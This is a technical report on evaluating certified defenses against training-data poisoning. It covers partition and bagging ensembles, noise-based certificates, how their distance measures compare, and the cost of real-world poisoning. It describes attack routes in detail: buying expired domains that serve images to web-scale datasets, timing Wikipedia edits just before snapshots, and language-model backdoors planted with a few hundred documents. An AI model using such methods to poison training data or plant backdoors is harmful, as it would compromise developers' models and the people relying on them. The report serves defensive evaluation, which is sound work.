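# How to evaluate certified defenses against data poisoning when attacks violate their assumptions

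## What a poisoning certificate guarantees

Data poisoning means changing a model's training data to change how the trained model behaves. Models learn from material that their developers did not write and mostly have not read, such as web pages, user messages and files uploaded by strangers. Anyone who can add to that material can try to add a poison, which is a training point that an attacker has inserted or altered. A certified defense is a training method with a mathematical proof that, as long as the attacker stays within a stated limit, a given prediction cannot change or the error cannot rise above a given bound. The proof depends on assumptions, and evaluating the defense mostly means checking whether they are true of the system at hand.

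Poisoning has happened outside the laboratory, though rarely. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, lists a few cases in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. Twitter users poisoned Microsoft's chatbot Tay within a day of its release in 2016. At about the same time, spammers sent millions of emails to try to retrain Gmail's spam filter in their favor. On VirusTotal, a malware-scanning service, attackers submitted many near-copies of one ransomware family, which caused the service to misclassify it. All three systems kept learning from new data after release, which let the attackers supply training data.

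Attackers can have different goals when they poison a model. In availability poisoning, they try to make the model bad at everything. Researchers showed early on that spam stuffed with words from ordinary mail could make a filter block ordinary mail. Any routine accuracy check would reveal that kind of damage. Targeted poisoning changes the prediction on a few chosen inputs and leaves the rest alone, so a routine check will probably miss it. A backdoor is also hard to notice because the model behaves normally until an input contains a trigger, such as a small patch in an image or a particular phrase, which makes the model produce the output the attacker chose.

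An attacker can plant a backdoor with very little poisoned data. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained language models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters on data that included documents in which gibberish followed a trigger phrase. The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 such documents, but not with 100. For the largest model, those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens. The attack's success depended on the number of poisoned documents and hardly at all on their share of the data. Certificates of the kind described below also count poisons in absolute numbers, so they can at least be compared with this result.

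### Tested defenses and proved ones

The evidence for most poisoning defenses comes from tests. A researcher proposes a defense, such as a sanitization rule that removes suspicious points before training, then runs a handful of known attacks and reports how often they still succeed. Once the defense is published, attackers can design new attacks against it. *Run-Off Election* (Rezaei, Banihashem and colleagues, 2023) describes this history as a "cat and mouse" game in which stronger attacks, adapted to each new defense, quickly break it. The same has happened with defenses against evasion attacks, which alter the test input rather than the training data. NIST cites one team that defeated 13 of these published defenses by designing attacks for each of them.

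Even without an adaptive attacker, test results poorly predict how a defense will perform in other settings. *SoK* (2025), a review of how researchers evaluate backdoor defenses, found that existing defenses fail to generalize across trigger types, especially on large datasets. It also found that papers often use arbitrary and typically low poisoning rates, with no common benchmark, which favors the defense.

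A poisoning certificate is a proved limit on what any attack within a threat model can do, including attacks that nobody has invented yet. The threat model specifies what the attacker can change, how much of it, and what the attacker knows. For a single prediction, the limit is usually a certified radius, the largest attack size for which the prediction provably does not change.

The most popular way to obtain such a radius is to train many models on different parts or samples of the data and combine their predictions by vote, according to *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (Rose and Oprea, 2026). *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues, 2026) describes partition aggregation, the version that splits the data into disjoint parts, as the current state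 of the art against general poisoning. Partition aggregation is also the easiest version to understand, since its central theorem needs little more than counting.

### Deep Partition Aggregation

Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, introduced the method, usually shortened to DPA. It has three stages.

The first is the split, in which a hash function turns each training point into a whole number, and the remainder after dividing that number by k decides which of k partitions the point joins. For images, Levine and Feizi add up the pixel values. Almost any rule will do, provided that the number depends only on the point itself, so that adding, deleting or reordering other points never moves it to a different partition. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) extends DPA to graphs, whose nodes may depend on one another, and still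 requires that the value of one object not affect the partition of another.

On each partition, the defense then trains one base classifier, a model whose vote the ensemble will count. Training must be deterministic, meaning that the same partition always yields the same classifier.

At prediction time, all k base classifiers look at the test input, each votes for a class, and the class with the most votes wins. If two classes tie, the one with the smaller index wins. (The index is just the class's number in the list of classes.)

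Write n_c for the number of votes that the winning class c receives. The certified radius of the prediction is then

> radius = floor( (n_c − max over other classes c′ of (n_c′ + t)) / 2 )

where t is 1 if c′ has the smaller index, and so would win a tie against c, and 0 otherwise. Levine and Feizi measure the attack by the number of insertions and deletions that separate the clean training set from the poisoned one; replacing a point takes one of each.

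The guarantee holds because inserting or deleting one point changes at most one vote. The hash places that point in a single partition. The other k − 1 partitions keep the same contents, so they produce the same classifiers and the same votes. In the worst case, the changed vote moves from the winner to the runner-up and shrinks the gap between them by two, which is why the formula contains a 2. After r insertions or deletions, the gap has shrunk by at most 2r. If it was at least 2r to begin with (2r + 1 if the rival wins ties), the winner still wins.

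An ensemble of k = 50 models is trained on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. On one test image, 31 models vote for one class, 12 vote for the runner-up, and the other seven are split among other classes. The gap is 19 votes, and half of that, rounded down, gives a radius of 9. (If the runner-up wins ties, subtracting one from the gap first also gives 9.) If an attacker switches nine votes from the leading class to the runner-up, the count becomes 22 to 21 and the prediction stands. Switching a tenth makes it 21 to 22, and the prediction flips.

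This argument holds whatever the poisons look like and however the attacker found them. It also holds if the attacker knows the hash function. A sum of pixel values is easy to manipulate, so an attacker who knows the rule can choose which partition each poison lands in. The proof already allows for this because it assumes that every poison lands in a different partition and changes the vote that does the most damage.

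The assumption that each changed image flips one vote is pessimistic. In the running example, each partition holds about a thousand images, and a single inserted image would have to change that partition's prediction on one particular test image, which presumably it often could not do. The radius is therefore a lower bound on what the ensemble can withstand. An attacker needs at least ten poisons, and ten may not be enough. For attackers who change only labels, Mohgaonkar and colleagues tighten the bound by computing how many label changes each base classifier can withstand and adding up the results across the ensemble. On CIFAR-10, ten partitions analyzed this way certify up to 26.5% more label changes in the median than a thousand partitions under the one-change-one-vote assumption.

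### What the guarantee covers

A certificate guarantees that a prediction will not change under attacks up to a certain size, but the prediction may still be wrong. If the 31 votes in the example go to the wrong class, the radius is still 9. Levine and Feizi therefore report certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that the ensemble both classifies correctly and certifies at a given attack size. They summarize it with the median radius, the attack size at which certified accuracy falls to 50%.

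The guarantee does not require a clean training set, as Ghitu and Wicker (2026) note in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*. The developer can compute the radius from the data actually collected, even if it already contains poisons, because the theorem applies to any starting dataset and the distance between two datasets is the same in both directions. If the collected data gave the 31 to 12 vote, and at most nine insertions and deletions separate it from the clean data, then the clean data would have produced the same prediction. The developer need not know which points are bad, but does need some reason to believe that there are at most nine of them.

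A backdoor attacker alters the test input as well as the training data. Wang and Feizi (2023), in *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks*, hold that DPA also protects against backdoors, provided the trigger alone does not fool a model trained on clean data. The guarantee therefore depends on the votes on the image with the trigger already added. If the clean ensemble votes 31 to 12 for the right class on that image, nine poisons cannot make the trigger work. The same split on the original image guarantees nothing about the altered one. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) reserves the term "backdoor robustness" for guarantees that cover simultaneous changes to the training data and the test input, and obtains one by combining DPA with random noise on the test input.

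### The price in accuracy

The CIFAR-10 results of Levine and Feizi, on 50,000 training images, are the baseline from which later work starts.

| Partitions (k) | Images per partition (about) | Average accuracy of a base classifier | Accuracy of the ensemble without attack | Median radius | Ceiling (k/2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1,000 | 56.39% | 70.16% | 9 | 25 |
| 250 | 200 | 35.17% | 55.65% | 5 | 125 |
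| 1,000 | 50 | 23.20% | 44.52% | none | 500 |

Nine insertions or deletions amount to 0.018% of a training set of 50,000, and the ensemble that certifies predictions against that many changes misclassifies three in ten test images even without an attack. With 1,000 partitions, there is no median radius, because certified accuracy cannot exceed ordinary accuracy, which is below one half.

The radius is half the gap in votes, and k models can produce a gap of at most k, so the radius cannot exceed k/2. With 50 models, the maximum is 25, which requires every model to agree. A larger k raises this maximum but leaves each base classifier with fewer examples to learn from. The classifiers then become less accurate and their votes more scattered, which narrows the gaps that the certificate depends on.

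Whether more partitions increase the certified radius depends on the task. On MNIST, a much easier dataset of handwritten digits, going from 1,200 partitions to 3,000 raised Levine and Feizi's median radius from 448 to 509 and lowered accuracy only from 95.85% to 93.36%. On German traffic signs, going from 50 partitions to 100 cut the median radius from 20 to 4. Apparently 20 examples are enough for a digit classifier to learn something useful, while a classifier for 43 kinds of traffic sign learns little from a few hundred. As a rule of thumb, Wang and Feizi divide the size of the dataset by the number of examples the learner needs for the task to estimate how many base models one can deploy before accuracy suffers.

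The median also doesn't show that a large ensemble can protect some inputs against attacks that a small one could never certify. Rezaei and colleagues, using an improved method with 250 partitions, certify 25.41% of CIFAR-10 test images against 40 insertions or deletions, while a vote among 50 models cannot certify any. An evaluator who cares about a few high-stakes predictions might reasonably prefer the larger ensemble despite its lower accuracy, and should compare certified accuracy across all attack sizes before choosing.

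Researchers have improved on the baseline without changing its logic much. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) lets the partitions overlap in a controlled way, which raises certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 by up to 3.87 percentage points. Rezaei and colleagues add a second round of voting, in which every base classifier votes for one of the two leading classes. In the running example, if five of the seven scattered votes went to the winner and two to the runner-up, the margin would grow from 19 to 22.

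Rezaei and colleagues also train each partition's classifier several times with different random seeds and average the copies. With 50 partitions and 16 copies of each classifier, they certify 52.71% of CIFAR-10 test images at 10 changes, which puts the median a little above the original 9. With 32 copies, they report 51.83% at 18 changes, which would be a far bigger advance. That figure deserves some caution because the 16-copy version reaches only 33.42% at 18 changes, and it is hard to see why doubling the copies should add 18 points. On the traffic signs, the same doubling adds less than half a percentage point at every attack size they report.

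An ensemble can take less time to train than a single large network, because each base classifier trains on little data and can be a smaller network. On a version of ImageNet with about 1.3 million training photos, Wang and Feizi trained a 16-partition ensemble of narrower networks in 2.9 hours, compared with 5.3 hours for one large network on all the data. The ensemble was slower at prediction, taking 119 seconds for 50,000 images compared with 15 seconds for the single network.

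Certified radii for language models can come close to the maximum. Ghitu and Wicker fine-tuned 500 copies of a small language model, each on 100 examples of calling software tools, and had the copies vote on which tool to call. They certified that poisoning cannot steer the vote to a particular wrong call, which is a somewhat weaker property than the one DPA certifies. The median radius was 249 out of a possible 250. Accuracy was 67%, against 40% for the model without fine-tuning. A hundred examples per copy helped this much because every copy started from a model already trained on other data, which the certificate does not cover.

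The trade-off between resistance and accuracy appears in tests as well as in proofs. *The energetic cost of mitigating AI attacks in cellular networks* (2026) tested DPA on a dataset in which 20% of the samples were poisoned. More partitions reduced both the success rate of targeted attacks and the model's accuracy, and the study warns that a low attack success rate means little when accuracy is poor. With the number of partitions fixed, attacks succeeded less than 1% of the time at poisoning rates up to 15%, and 28% of the time at a rate of 40%. These are test results, so a better attack might succeed more often.

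### What is left to test

Later parts of this report discuss two other families of certified defense. Bagging trains each base classifier on a random sample of the training set, so one poison can appear in several classifiers' samples, and its certificates usually hold with high probability rather than with certainty. Jacob Steinhardt and colleagues introduced error bounds for outlier filters in 2017. These bounds limit the total test error of a model trained on filtered data, but they do not guarantee any individual prediction.

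Testers normally gain confidence in security software when strong attacks on it fail, but this method is less informative for all of these defenses. Suppose a tester inserts nine poisons into the training data of the 50-model ensemble and tries to flip the image with the 31 to 12 vote. If the assumptions hold, the theorem guarantees that the attack will fail, however clever it is, so running it even a hundred times would use computing time without adding any evidence to the proof.

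If nine poisons did flip the prediction, one of the theorem's assumptions must not have held, because the theorem is correct. Perhaps a preprocessing step reads all 50,000 images and passes its result to every base classifier, so a single poison can affect all 50 votes. Perhaps training is not deterministic, and votes change between runs even without an attack. Or the data pipeline may have turned the tester's nine poisons into ninety by copying them. An attacker with a limited budget has good reason to look for such gaps, because the proof rules out any other successful attack within that budget. An evaluator therefore has to check each assumption against the system as its developers built it.

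## Which changes to the training data the certificate counts

A certified radius is a distance between the clean dataset and the poisoned one, and certificates measure that distance differently. A radius of 9 covers nine rewritten images under one method but only four under another. An evaluator has to know what one unit stands for before asking whether a real attacker could exceed the radius.

An attacker can change a training set by inserting a new point, such as an image with its label, or by deleting or modifying an existing one. A modification may change the label, and one that changes only the label is called a label flip. Some defenses resist label flips far better than other modifications.

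DPA counts insertions and deletions, so it measures the distance between the clean and poisoned datasets as the number of points that are in one but not the other (the symmetric difference). A modification counts as two changes because it deletes the old version of a point and inserts a new one. The test image with 31 votes against 12 has a radius of 9, so the certificate covers any combination of up to nine insertions and deletions, but only four modifications, since a fifth would bring the distance to ten.

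### When a modification reaches two partitions

An edited image counts twice because it can change the votes of two base classifiers. DPA assigns each image to a partition by its pixel sum modulo the number of partitions. With 50 partitions, an edit that raises an image's pixel sum from 370,007 to 370,012 moves the image from partition 7 to partition 12. One base classifier loses a training image and another gains one, so both votes can change. If the edit shifted the sum by a multiple of 50, the image would stay in its partition and only one vote could change. But the attacker chooses the edit, so the evaluator has to assume two. Rose and Oprea state the general rule that, with hashed partitions, replacing m points can affect at most 2m partitions.

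A label flip leaves the pixels unchanged, so the image stays in its partition and only one vote can change. The radius of 9 therefore covers nine label flips, as Levine and Feizi point out in an appendix. Each flip adds two to the symmetric difference, so the definition of the distance alone would suggest that the radius covers only four. The higher number depends on the hash ignoring labels. If a developer hashes the whole stored record, including the label, a flip can move the image to another partition, and the radius covers only four flips.

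For attackers who can change only labels, Levine and Feizi offer a stronger variant of DPA. It sorts the images and assigns them to the partitions in turn. Every base classifier learns from all 50,000 images without labels, but sees labels only for its own partition. With 1,000 partitions on CIFAR-10, the median radius is 392 label flips and accuracy is 89.02%. Ordinary DPA with that many partitions has no median radius. The improvement depends on assuming that the attacker cannot change the images, so the radius of 392 does not cover insertions. A single inserted image would reach every base classifier and shift the position of every image sorted after it.

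### The bagging certificate

The certificate for bagging, where each base classifier trains on a random sample, uses a different distance. Jia, Cao and Gong (2020), in *Intrinsic Certified Robustness of Bagging against Data Poisoning Attacks*, define the size of an attack that turns dataset D into D′ as

> attack size = max(|D|, |D′|) − |D ∩ D′|

where |D| is the number of points in D, and D ∩ D′ contains the points that the two datasets share. Ten modifications leave the size of the dataset unchanged and remove ten points from the overlap, so the attack size is 10, where DPA would count 20. If an attacker makes i insertions and d deletions, the attack size is the larger of i and d, where DPA would count i + d. It follows that a DPA radius of ρ guarantees a radius of at least ρ/2, rounded down, in the bagging count. In the other direction, a bagging radius of R covers every attack with a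 symmetric difference of up to R, and R modifications as well.

The certificate itself rests on the chance that a sample contains a poison. Each base classifier trains on s points drawn at random from the n training points, with replacement, so the same point can come up twice. If the attacker has modified r points, a single draw misses all of them with probability 1 − r/n. The chance that a sample contains at least one poison is

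> q = 1 − (1 − r/n)^s

A classifier whose sample contains no poison votes as it would have on clean data. The proof assumes nothing about the other classifiers, so in the worst case they all switch from the winner to the runner-up. The winner's share of the vote, p₁, falls by at most q, and the runner-up's share, p₂, rises by at most q. The prediction stands as long as

> p₁ − p₂ > 2q

and the radius is the largest r that satisfies this. Jia and colleagues prove that nobody can certify a larger radius from these two shares without assuming something about how the base classifiers learn.

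Insertions alone or deletions alone do less damage than modifications. Deleting points puts nothing new into any sample, so the attacker can only take votes away from the winner, and the condition becomes p₁ − p₂ > q. For insertions it is p₁ − p₂ > (1 + r/n)^s − 1. When the attack and the lead are small, both conditions allow about twice as many changes as the condition for modifications. DPA's distance already reflects this ratio, because it counts a modification as two changes. Bagging's distance counts every change as one, so the ratio appears only when one computes a separate radius for each kind of change.

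Random samples turn out to offer almost the same protection as disjoint partitions. Levine and Feizi work through a case with 60,000 training points, 50 points per model and 200 flipped labels. With random samples, the chance that a model's data includes a flipped label is 0.154. With disjoint partitions there are 1,200 models, and in the worst case each flip lands in a different one, which affects 200/1,200, or 0.167, of them. The leading class needs a lead of twice that, so about 31 percentage points with random samples and 33 with disjoint ones. Random samples do slightly better because some of them contain two or more flipped labels, and the attacker gains nothing from the extra ones. (Levine and Feizi draw each sample without replacement. The formula for q above also gives 0.154.)

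With partitions, the developer can count the votes exactly. Bagging has too many possible samples to train a model on each, so the developer trains models on some of them and estimates p₁ and p₂ from their votes. Jia and colleagues train 1,000 models and compute a lower limit for p₁ and an upper limit for p₂. They set these limits so that the chance of reporting too large a radius for even one test image is at most 0.1%. This is the chance of error from the defender's random sampling, not the chance that an attack succeeds.

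Uncertainty about the vote shares reduces the radius considerably. Suppose bagging with 1,000 images per sample gave the test image in the running example the same shares as before, 62% against 24%. If those shares were exact, the prediction would survive 10 modifications. But 50 models are too few to establish them. With a 0.1% chance of error allowed for this one image, 31 votes out of 50 show only that the true share is at least 35%, while 12 out of 50 are compatible with a share as high as 51%. The method would therefore have to abstain, meaning it would give no prediction. With 1,000 models and the same shares, the radius would be 7, or 5 if the same 0.1% had to cover all 10,000 test images at once.

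Another gap is that the theorem concerns the vote over all possible samples, while a deployed ensemble uses only some of them. If an attack inside the radius left the two classes almost tied, an ensemble trained on the poisoned data could still predict the wrong one by chance.

### Noise on the labels or the images

Bagging is one form of randomized smoothing, in which the defender randomizes the data many times, trains a model on each version and takes a vote. The randomness is meant to mask the effect of a small enough attack. The defender can also randomize the labels or the images, and the choice of what to randomize determines which changes the certificate covers.

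Elan Rosenfeld and colleagues applied it to labels in 2020. Levine and Feizi describe the method as equivalent to flipping each training label at random with a fixed probability and taking the consensus of the resulting models. Training all those models would take a lot of computation, so Rosenfeld's team used linear classifiers, for which they could calculate the consensus directly. This also makes the certificate exact, with no chance of error. Its median radius on CIFAR-10 was 175 label flips.

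Weber, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *RAB*, add noise to the images instead. They make 1,000 copies of the training set, add fresh Gaussian noise to every image in every copy, and train one model on each. Their certificate limits the total amount of change across the whole dataset:

> √(‖δ₁‖² + … + ‖δₙ‖²) < (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂))

Here δᵢ is the attacker's change to image i, and ‖δᵢ‖ is its L2 size, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the pixel values. σ is the strength of the noise, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function, which increases with a class's share of the vote. The formula does not limit how many images the attacker may change.

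In practice the limit is very tight. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1 and σ = 0.2, the setting Weber and colleagues use for CIFAR-10, vote shares of 62% and 24% would give a radius of about 0.1. Turning a single black image white is a change of about 55. Levine and Feizi note that the largest certificate in an early version of *RAB* covered a total change of 2 pixels across all 13,007 images in a dataset of handwritten 1s and 7s.

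That radius of 0.1 still covers attacks that DPA does not. An attacker could change one color value by the smallest possible step, 1/255, in each of about 665 images before reaching the limit, because the squared changes add up slowly. In DPA, each such edit changes the pixel sum by one and moves the image to the next partition, so five invisible edits exceed the radius of 9. However, DPA covers four images rewritten from scratch, a change that far exceeds a total L2 size of 0.1.

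The L2 certificate also doesn't cover changes to labels. A backdoor attacker typically adds a trigger to some training images and gives them the wrong label. Weber and colleagues guarantee that the prediction would be the same if the triggers were absent from the training images but the attacker's labels remained. If the wrong labels alone change the prediction, the attack can succeed even though the guarantee holds. Weber and colleagues acknowledge that label flipping remains a threat.

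In small experiments, they fine-tuned pretrained models on 0.1% of MNIST or CIFAR-10 (60 or 50 images), with triggers of L2 norm 0.1. They certified correct classification for about 24% of the test images whose trigger fooled an undefended model.

### Changes to every training point

Some attackers can alter every row of a dataset. *Provable Robustness against a Union of ℓ0 Adversarial Attacks* (Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2024) gives the example of a sensor network in which each sensor supplies one column of a table, so an attacker who controls one sensor can change every row, both in training and at test time. DPA would count such an attack on 50,000 rows as a distance of 100,000, far outside a certified radius of 9.

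The total L2 certificate in principle allows changes to every point, but its radius of 0.1 is too small to cover any actual edit to all 50,000 images. Spread evenly, the radius allows each image a change of 0.00045, about a ninth of the smallest step that a color value can take.

Hammoudeh and Lowd defend against this attacker with feature partition aggregation, which adapts DPA by splitting the data by columns instead of rows. Every model trains on all the rows but only some of the columns. For images, each model uses a fixed set of pixel positions in every training image and in the test image. An attacker who controls one position can therefore change only one vote, however many images they alter there. The radius is again half the gap in votes, but it is now measured in changed features.

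On CIFAR-10, the median radius is 13 pixel positions out of 1,024, with an accuracy of 62.4%. That accuracy is surprisingly high, since each of the ensemble's 115 models uses only about nine pixels. On a weather dataset with 128 columns, the median radius is 4 columns.

Splitting the columns loses the protection that splitting the rows gave against inserted images and flipped labels, because every model trains on part of each image and on all the labels. The main certificate assumes that the attacker leaves the labels alone, though a supplement to the paper has results for attackers who change them. A developer worried about strangers uploading images gets no protection from feature partitions, although DPA gives none against a faulty or hostile camera.

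### Threat models in one notation

Rose and Oprea's 2026 framework makes these differences easier to see by describing an attacker with four limits: how many training points the attacker can change, how far each point's features can move, whether its label can change, and how far the test input can move. Written in that order, the limits form a threat vector. Here is a slightly simplified version of their comparison of earlier methods.

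| Method | What the defense randomizes | Threat vector | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bagging | Which points each model sees | (r, ∞, 1, 0) | r points, rewritten in any way, labels included |
| Label smoothing (Rosenfeld's team) | Labels | (r, 0, 1, 0) | r labels, with the images intact |
| BagFlip | Which points each model sees, features and labels | (r, f, ℓ, t) | r points with at most f changed features each, possibly labels, and t features of the test input |
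| RAB | Images | No exact equivalent | Any number of images, within one total L2 budget |

BagFlip is a 2022 method that combines bagging with random flips of feature values and labels. It treats the label as another feature, so it can certify against label changes only if labels and features have the same number of possible values. Rose and Oprea note that it cannot certify against label changes when the data has black-and-white pixels and ten classes.

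RAB does not fit the vector because it sets no limit per point. But if an attacker changes r points by at most ε each in L2 norm, the total change is at most ε√r, so a total budget of R covers such an attack on any number of points below (R/ε)².

The framework also produces new certificates for combinations of sampling and noise, using f-divergences, which measure how far apart two probability distributions are. Poisoning the dataset shifts the distribution of the noisy samples that the models train on. If the shift is small, the votes cannot change much, whatever the learning algorithm does with the samples. Rose and Oprea group the samples by how many poisons they contain, bound the shift for each group, and average the bounds, weighting each by how common its group is.

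In the case with 60,000 points, 50 per model and 200 changed points, plain bagging counts any sample containing a poisoned point as lost, which gives the figure of 0.154. Adding Gaussian noise can lower this figure if the attacker cannot change labels and can move each image only a limited L2 distance. With a limit of 1 and noise of σ = 0.5, a sample containing one poisoned point counts as only 68% lost under total variation, one of the simpler f-divergences. The overall figure drops to 0.107, so the winner needs a lead of 21 percentage points instead of 31. With a limit of 2, the figure rises to 0.147 and the noise helps very little. Rose and Oprea find the same pattern on MNIST, where the radius is much larger than plain bagging's with a limit of 1 but nearly the same with a limit of 2.

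Against backdoors, combining sampling with noise works far better than noise alone. On handwritten 1s and 7s, with changes of at most 1 per image, Rose and Oprea certify more than 45% of test images when 2% of the training points are poisons. RAB certifies essentially nothing beyond 0.5%. RAB trains every model on every poison, so its noise must grow with the square root of their number, while sampling leaves only a few poisons in each model's data. But adding noise to labels improved on plain bagging only in tasks with two classes, probably because a wrong label harms a model much more than a noisy pixel does.

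All four numbers in the threat vector describe an attacker who replaces existing points and never inserts or deletes any. The framework's certificates therefore do not directly apply for a developer who collects pages from the open web, where insertion is the obvious attack. The bagging formula for insertions would be the better starting point. Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues (2025), in *Abstract Gradient Training*, similarly distinguish attackers who can perturb existing data within bounds from attackers who can inject arbitrary points.

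### Comparing radii measured in different distances

An evaluator comparing two defenses should first decide which changes the attacker can make. People who upload images can insert points. Paid labelers can flip labels, and someone with write access to the stored dataset can modify or delete anything in it. The table shows how much each change counts under each of the four distances. "Outside" means that the certificate does not cover the change at any radius.

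| Change | Symmetric difference (DPA) | Bagging count | Total L2 size (RAB) | Changed features (feature partitions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insert one point | 1 | 1 | Outside | Outside |
| Delete one point | 1 | 1 | Outside | Outside |
| Modify one point, keeping its label | 2 | 1 | L2 size of the change | Number of features changed |
| Flip one label | 2, but only one vote if the hash ignores labels | 1 | Outside | Outside |
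| Change one feature by ε in all n points | 2n | n | ε√n | 1 |

Comparing the radii without this conversion is misleading. In the running example, DPA has a radius of 9 and bagging, certified for all 10,000 test images at once, has a radius of 5. Against modifications, however, DPA covers four and bagging covers five, and against insertions alone, both cover nine. Bagging differs from DPA in that it needed 1,000 models rather than 50 and carries a small chance of error.

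Published comparisons can have the same problem. Levine and Feizi write that the median certificates for bagging are smaller than those for their method, DPA, on MNIST and CIFAR-10. They appear to compare the numbers as reported, which favors DPA if the attacker modifies points, since each modification counts as two changes under DPA's certificate and only one under bagging's.

Hammoudeh and Lowd certify 41% of CIFAR-10 test images against changes to 25 pixel positions, which could mean 1.25 million altered pixels across 50,000 training images. They write that RAB certifies the equivalent of three pixels or fewer. Both figures are right, but the 1.25 million pixels all have to be in the same 25 positions. Their certificate doesn't cover a barely visible change to 26 positions in one training image, even though that change could be well within an L2 budget of 3.

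Even a valid conversion between units can hide protection that a certificate provides. Jia and colleagues compare bagging with a smoothing method that certifies a number of changed feature values. An MNIST image has 784 pixels and a label, so they divide that number by 785 and round down to get whole images. At 50 poisoned images, bagging has a certified accuracy of 96.95% on 1s and 7s, and the smoothing method has zero. This comparison is fair for an attacker who rewrites whole images. But a certificate against changes to any 784 pixels in the dataset rounds down to zero images, although it would stop an attacker who can change only a few hundred pixels.

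## Whether to count poisons by data point, web domain, contributor or duplicate cluster

Attackers often gain control of training data in batches. Someone who buys a website controls every image on it, and one person can upload files through many accounts. A certified radius of 9 images offers little security if the attacker's easiest move adds a thousand. The evaluator therefore has to choose whether to measure attack size in data points, web domains, contributors or clusters of near-duplicates.

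### Buying part of a dataset

Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, measured how much it costs an attacker to get such batches. Because of storage costs, privacy or copyright, many image datasets contain only web addresses and captions, and each developer downloads the images separately. Some of the domains expire, and whoever buys one can serve any image at its listed addresses, while the captions stay the same.

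In 2022, Carlini and colleagues checked which domains in ten datasets had expired and were for sale. They then calculated how much of each dataset $1,000 would buy, starting with the domains with the most images per dollar. The table includes three datasets released in 2023.

| Dataset | Images (millions) | Released | Share on expired domains | Share that $1,000 buys (at least) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
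| MMC4-FF | 375 | 2023 | 0.14% | 0.01% |
| Falcon RefinedWeb | 276 | 2023 | 0.24% | 0.02% |
| OBELISC | 353 | 2023 | 0.09% | 0.01% |
| LAION-2B-en | 2,323 | 2022 | 0.29% | 0.01% |
| LAION-2B-multi | 2,266 | 2022 | 0.55% | 0.02% |
| LAION-1B-nolang | 1,272 | 2022 | 0.37% | 0.02% |
| COYO-700M | 747 | 2022 | 1.51% | 0.10% |
| LAION-400M | 408 | 2021 | 0.71% | 0.05% |
| Conceptual 12M | 12 | 2021 | 1.19% | 0.12% |
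| CC-3M | 3.3 | 2018 | 1.04% | 0.08% |
| VGG Face | 2.6 | 2015 | 3.70% | 0.17% |
| FaceScrub | 0.10 | 2014 | 4.51% | 0.61% |
| PubFig | 0.06 | 2010 | 6.48% | 0.32% |

These shares are small, but 0.01% of LAION-2B-en is about 232,000 images. For LAION-400M, $60 was enough to buy control of 0.01%, or about 41,000 images. Older datasets tend to be more exposed, but $1,000 would have bought control of 0.1% of COYO-700M on the day of its release, after nearly a year of collection.

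Carlini and colleagues bought six expired domains per dataset and logged the requests to see whether anyone still downloads these lists. They counted more than 800 downloads in six months that they could have poisoned. They also simulated the attack by replacing 1,000 images in LAION-400M for each of ten targets and training an image-and-text model on the result. The model gave the target image the attacker's label in 60% of cases. A similar attack made a safety filter flag harmless images as unsafe in 90% of cases. They found no sign that anyone had actually carried out such an attack.

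A certificate that counts images cannot realistically cover this attack. Replacing 41,000 images is a symmetric difference of about 82,000. A partition ensemble needs at least two base classifiers per unit of radius, so certifying even one prediction against the $60 attack would take at least 163,000 of them, each trained on 2,500 images. The attack is tiny when counted by domain, since $60 buys around six domains at a typical price of about $10 a year.

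### Editing Wikipedia before a snapshot

Carlini and colleagues also describe an attack on Wikipedia that costs nothing. Anyone can edit an article, and other editors usually revert vandalism within minutes, but developers train on snapshots. Snapshots of the English edition begin on the 1st and 20th of each month and copy articles in a fixed order at a steady pace. An attacker can therefore use earlier snapshots to predict when a given article will be copied, usually to within about 30 minutes. An edit made just before that time stays in the snapshot even if someone reverts it later.

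About 32% of reversions take more than an hour. Carlini and colleagues estimate from the timing data that an attacker could get malicious edits into 6.5% of English articles. Their estimates for other languages range from 0.95% to 25.3%. They made no edits, and expect that rate limits and bans would keep a real attacker below these figures.

### Defenses and newer attacks

Carlini and colleagues propose defending against expired domains by publishing a cryptographic hash of each image in a dataset, so that the download tool can discard any image that has changed. This stops the attack but loses a lot of data, because websites often resize or re-encode their images, which changes the hash. Of the 3.3 million images in CC-3M, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, and only 1.1 million matched the originals. A perceptual hash tolerates such edits, but an attacker can craft a poisoned image that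 matches it.

"Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical" suggests copying Wikipedia articles in random order over 24 hours, which would protect about 89.5% of them from a badly timed snapshot. Wikipedia could also hold each snapshot for a day and apply the reversions that trusted moderators make in that time. Editors revert about half of malicious edits within five minutes and 90% within a day.

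Six of the datasets now have published hashes, and the most popular download tool can check them, but checking is optional. The three datasets from 2023 came out without hashes.

Hashes also don't protect against pages that were malicious from the start. Some opponents of AI run websites that serve crawlers endless generated pages, or text and code with deliberate errors. In *Anti-AI in the Wild*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) searched for this material in Common Crawl, the public web archive behind many language-model datasets. They found that from January through June 2026, the archive stored 564 distinct documents from three such sites, 495 of them from one site.

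The 495 pages are far outside a radius of 9 when counted by document, but within it when counted by site, because they come from only three sites. Quality filters remove most of these pages, but perhaps not enough. The filters used for FineWeb, a released training dataset, kept 3% of the archived pages from the largest site. At that rate, about 15 of the 495 would remain, which is still more than 9. Zhang and colleagues also found one page from the largest site, captured in 2025, in FineWeb itself.

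### Converting points to units

An evaluator who has a per-point radius can convert it to units. Sort the units by how many training points each holds, from largest to smallest, and call the sizes m₁, m₂, m₃ and so on. The certificate covers the attacker's insertion of any j units, where j is the largest number that satisfies

> m₁ + m₂ + … + m_j ≤ radius

The largest units come first because the evaluator does not know which ones are malicious and has to assume the worst.

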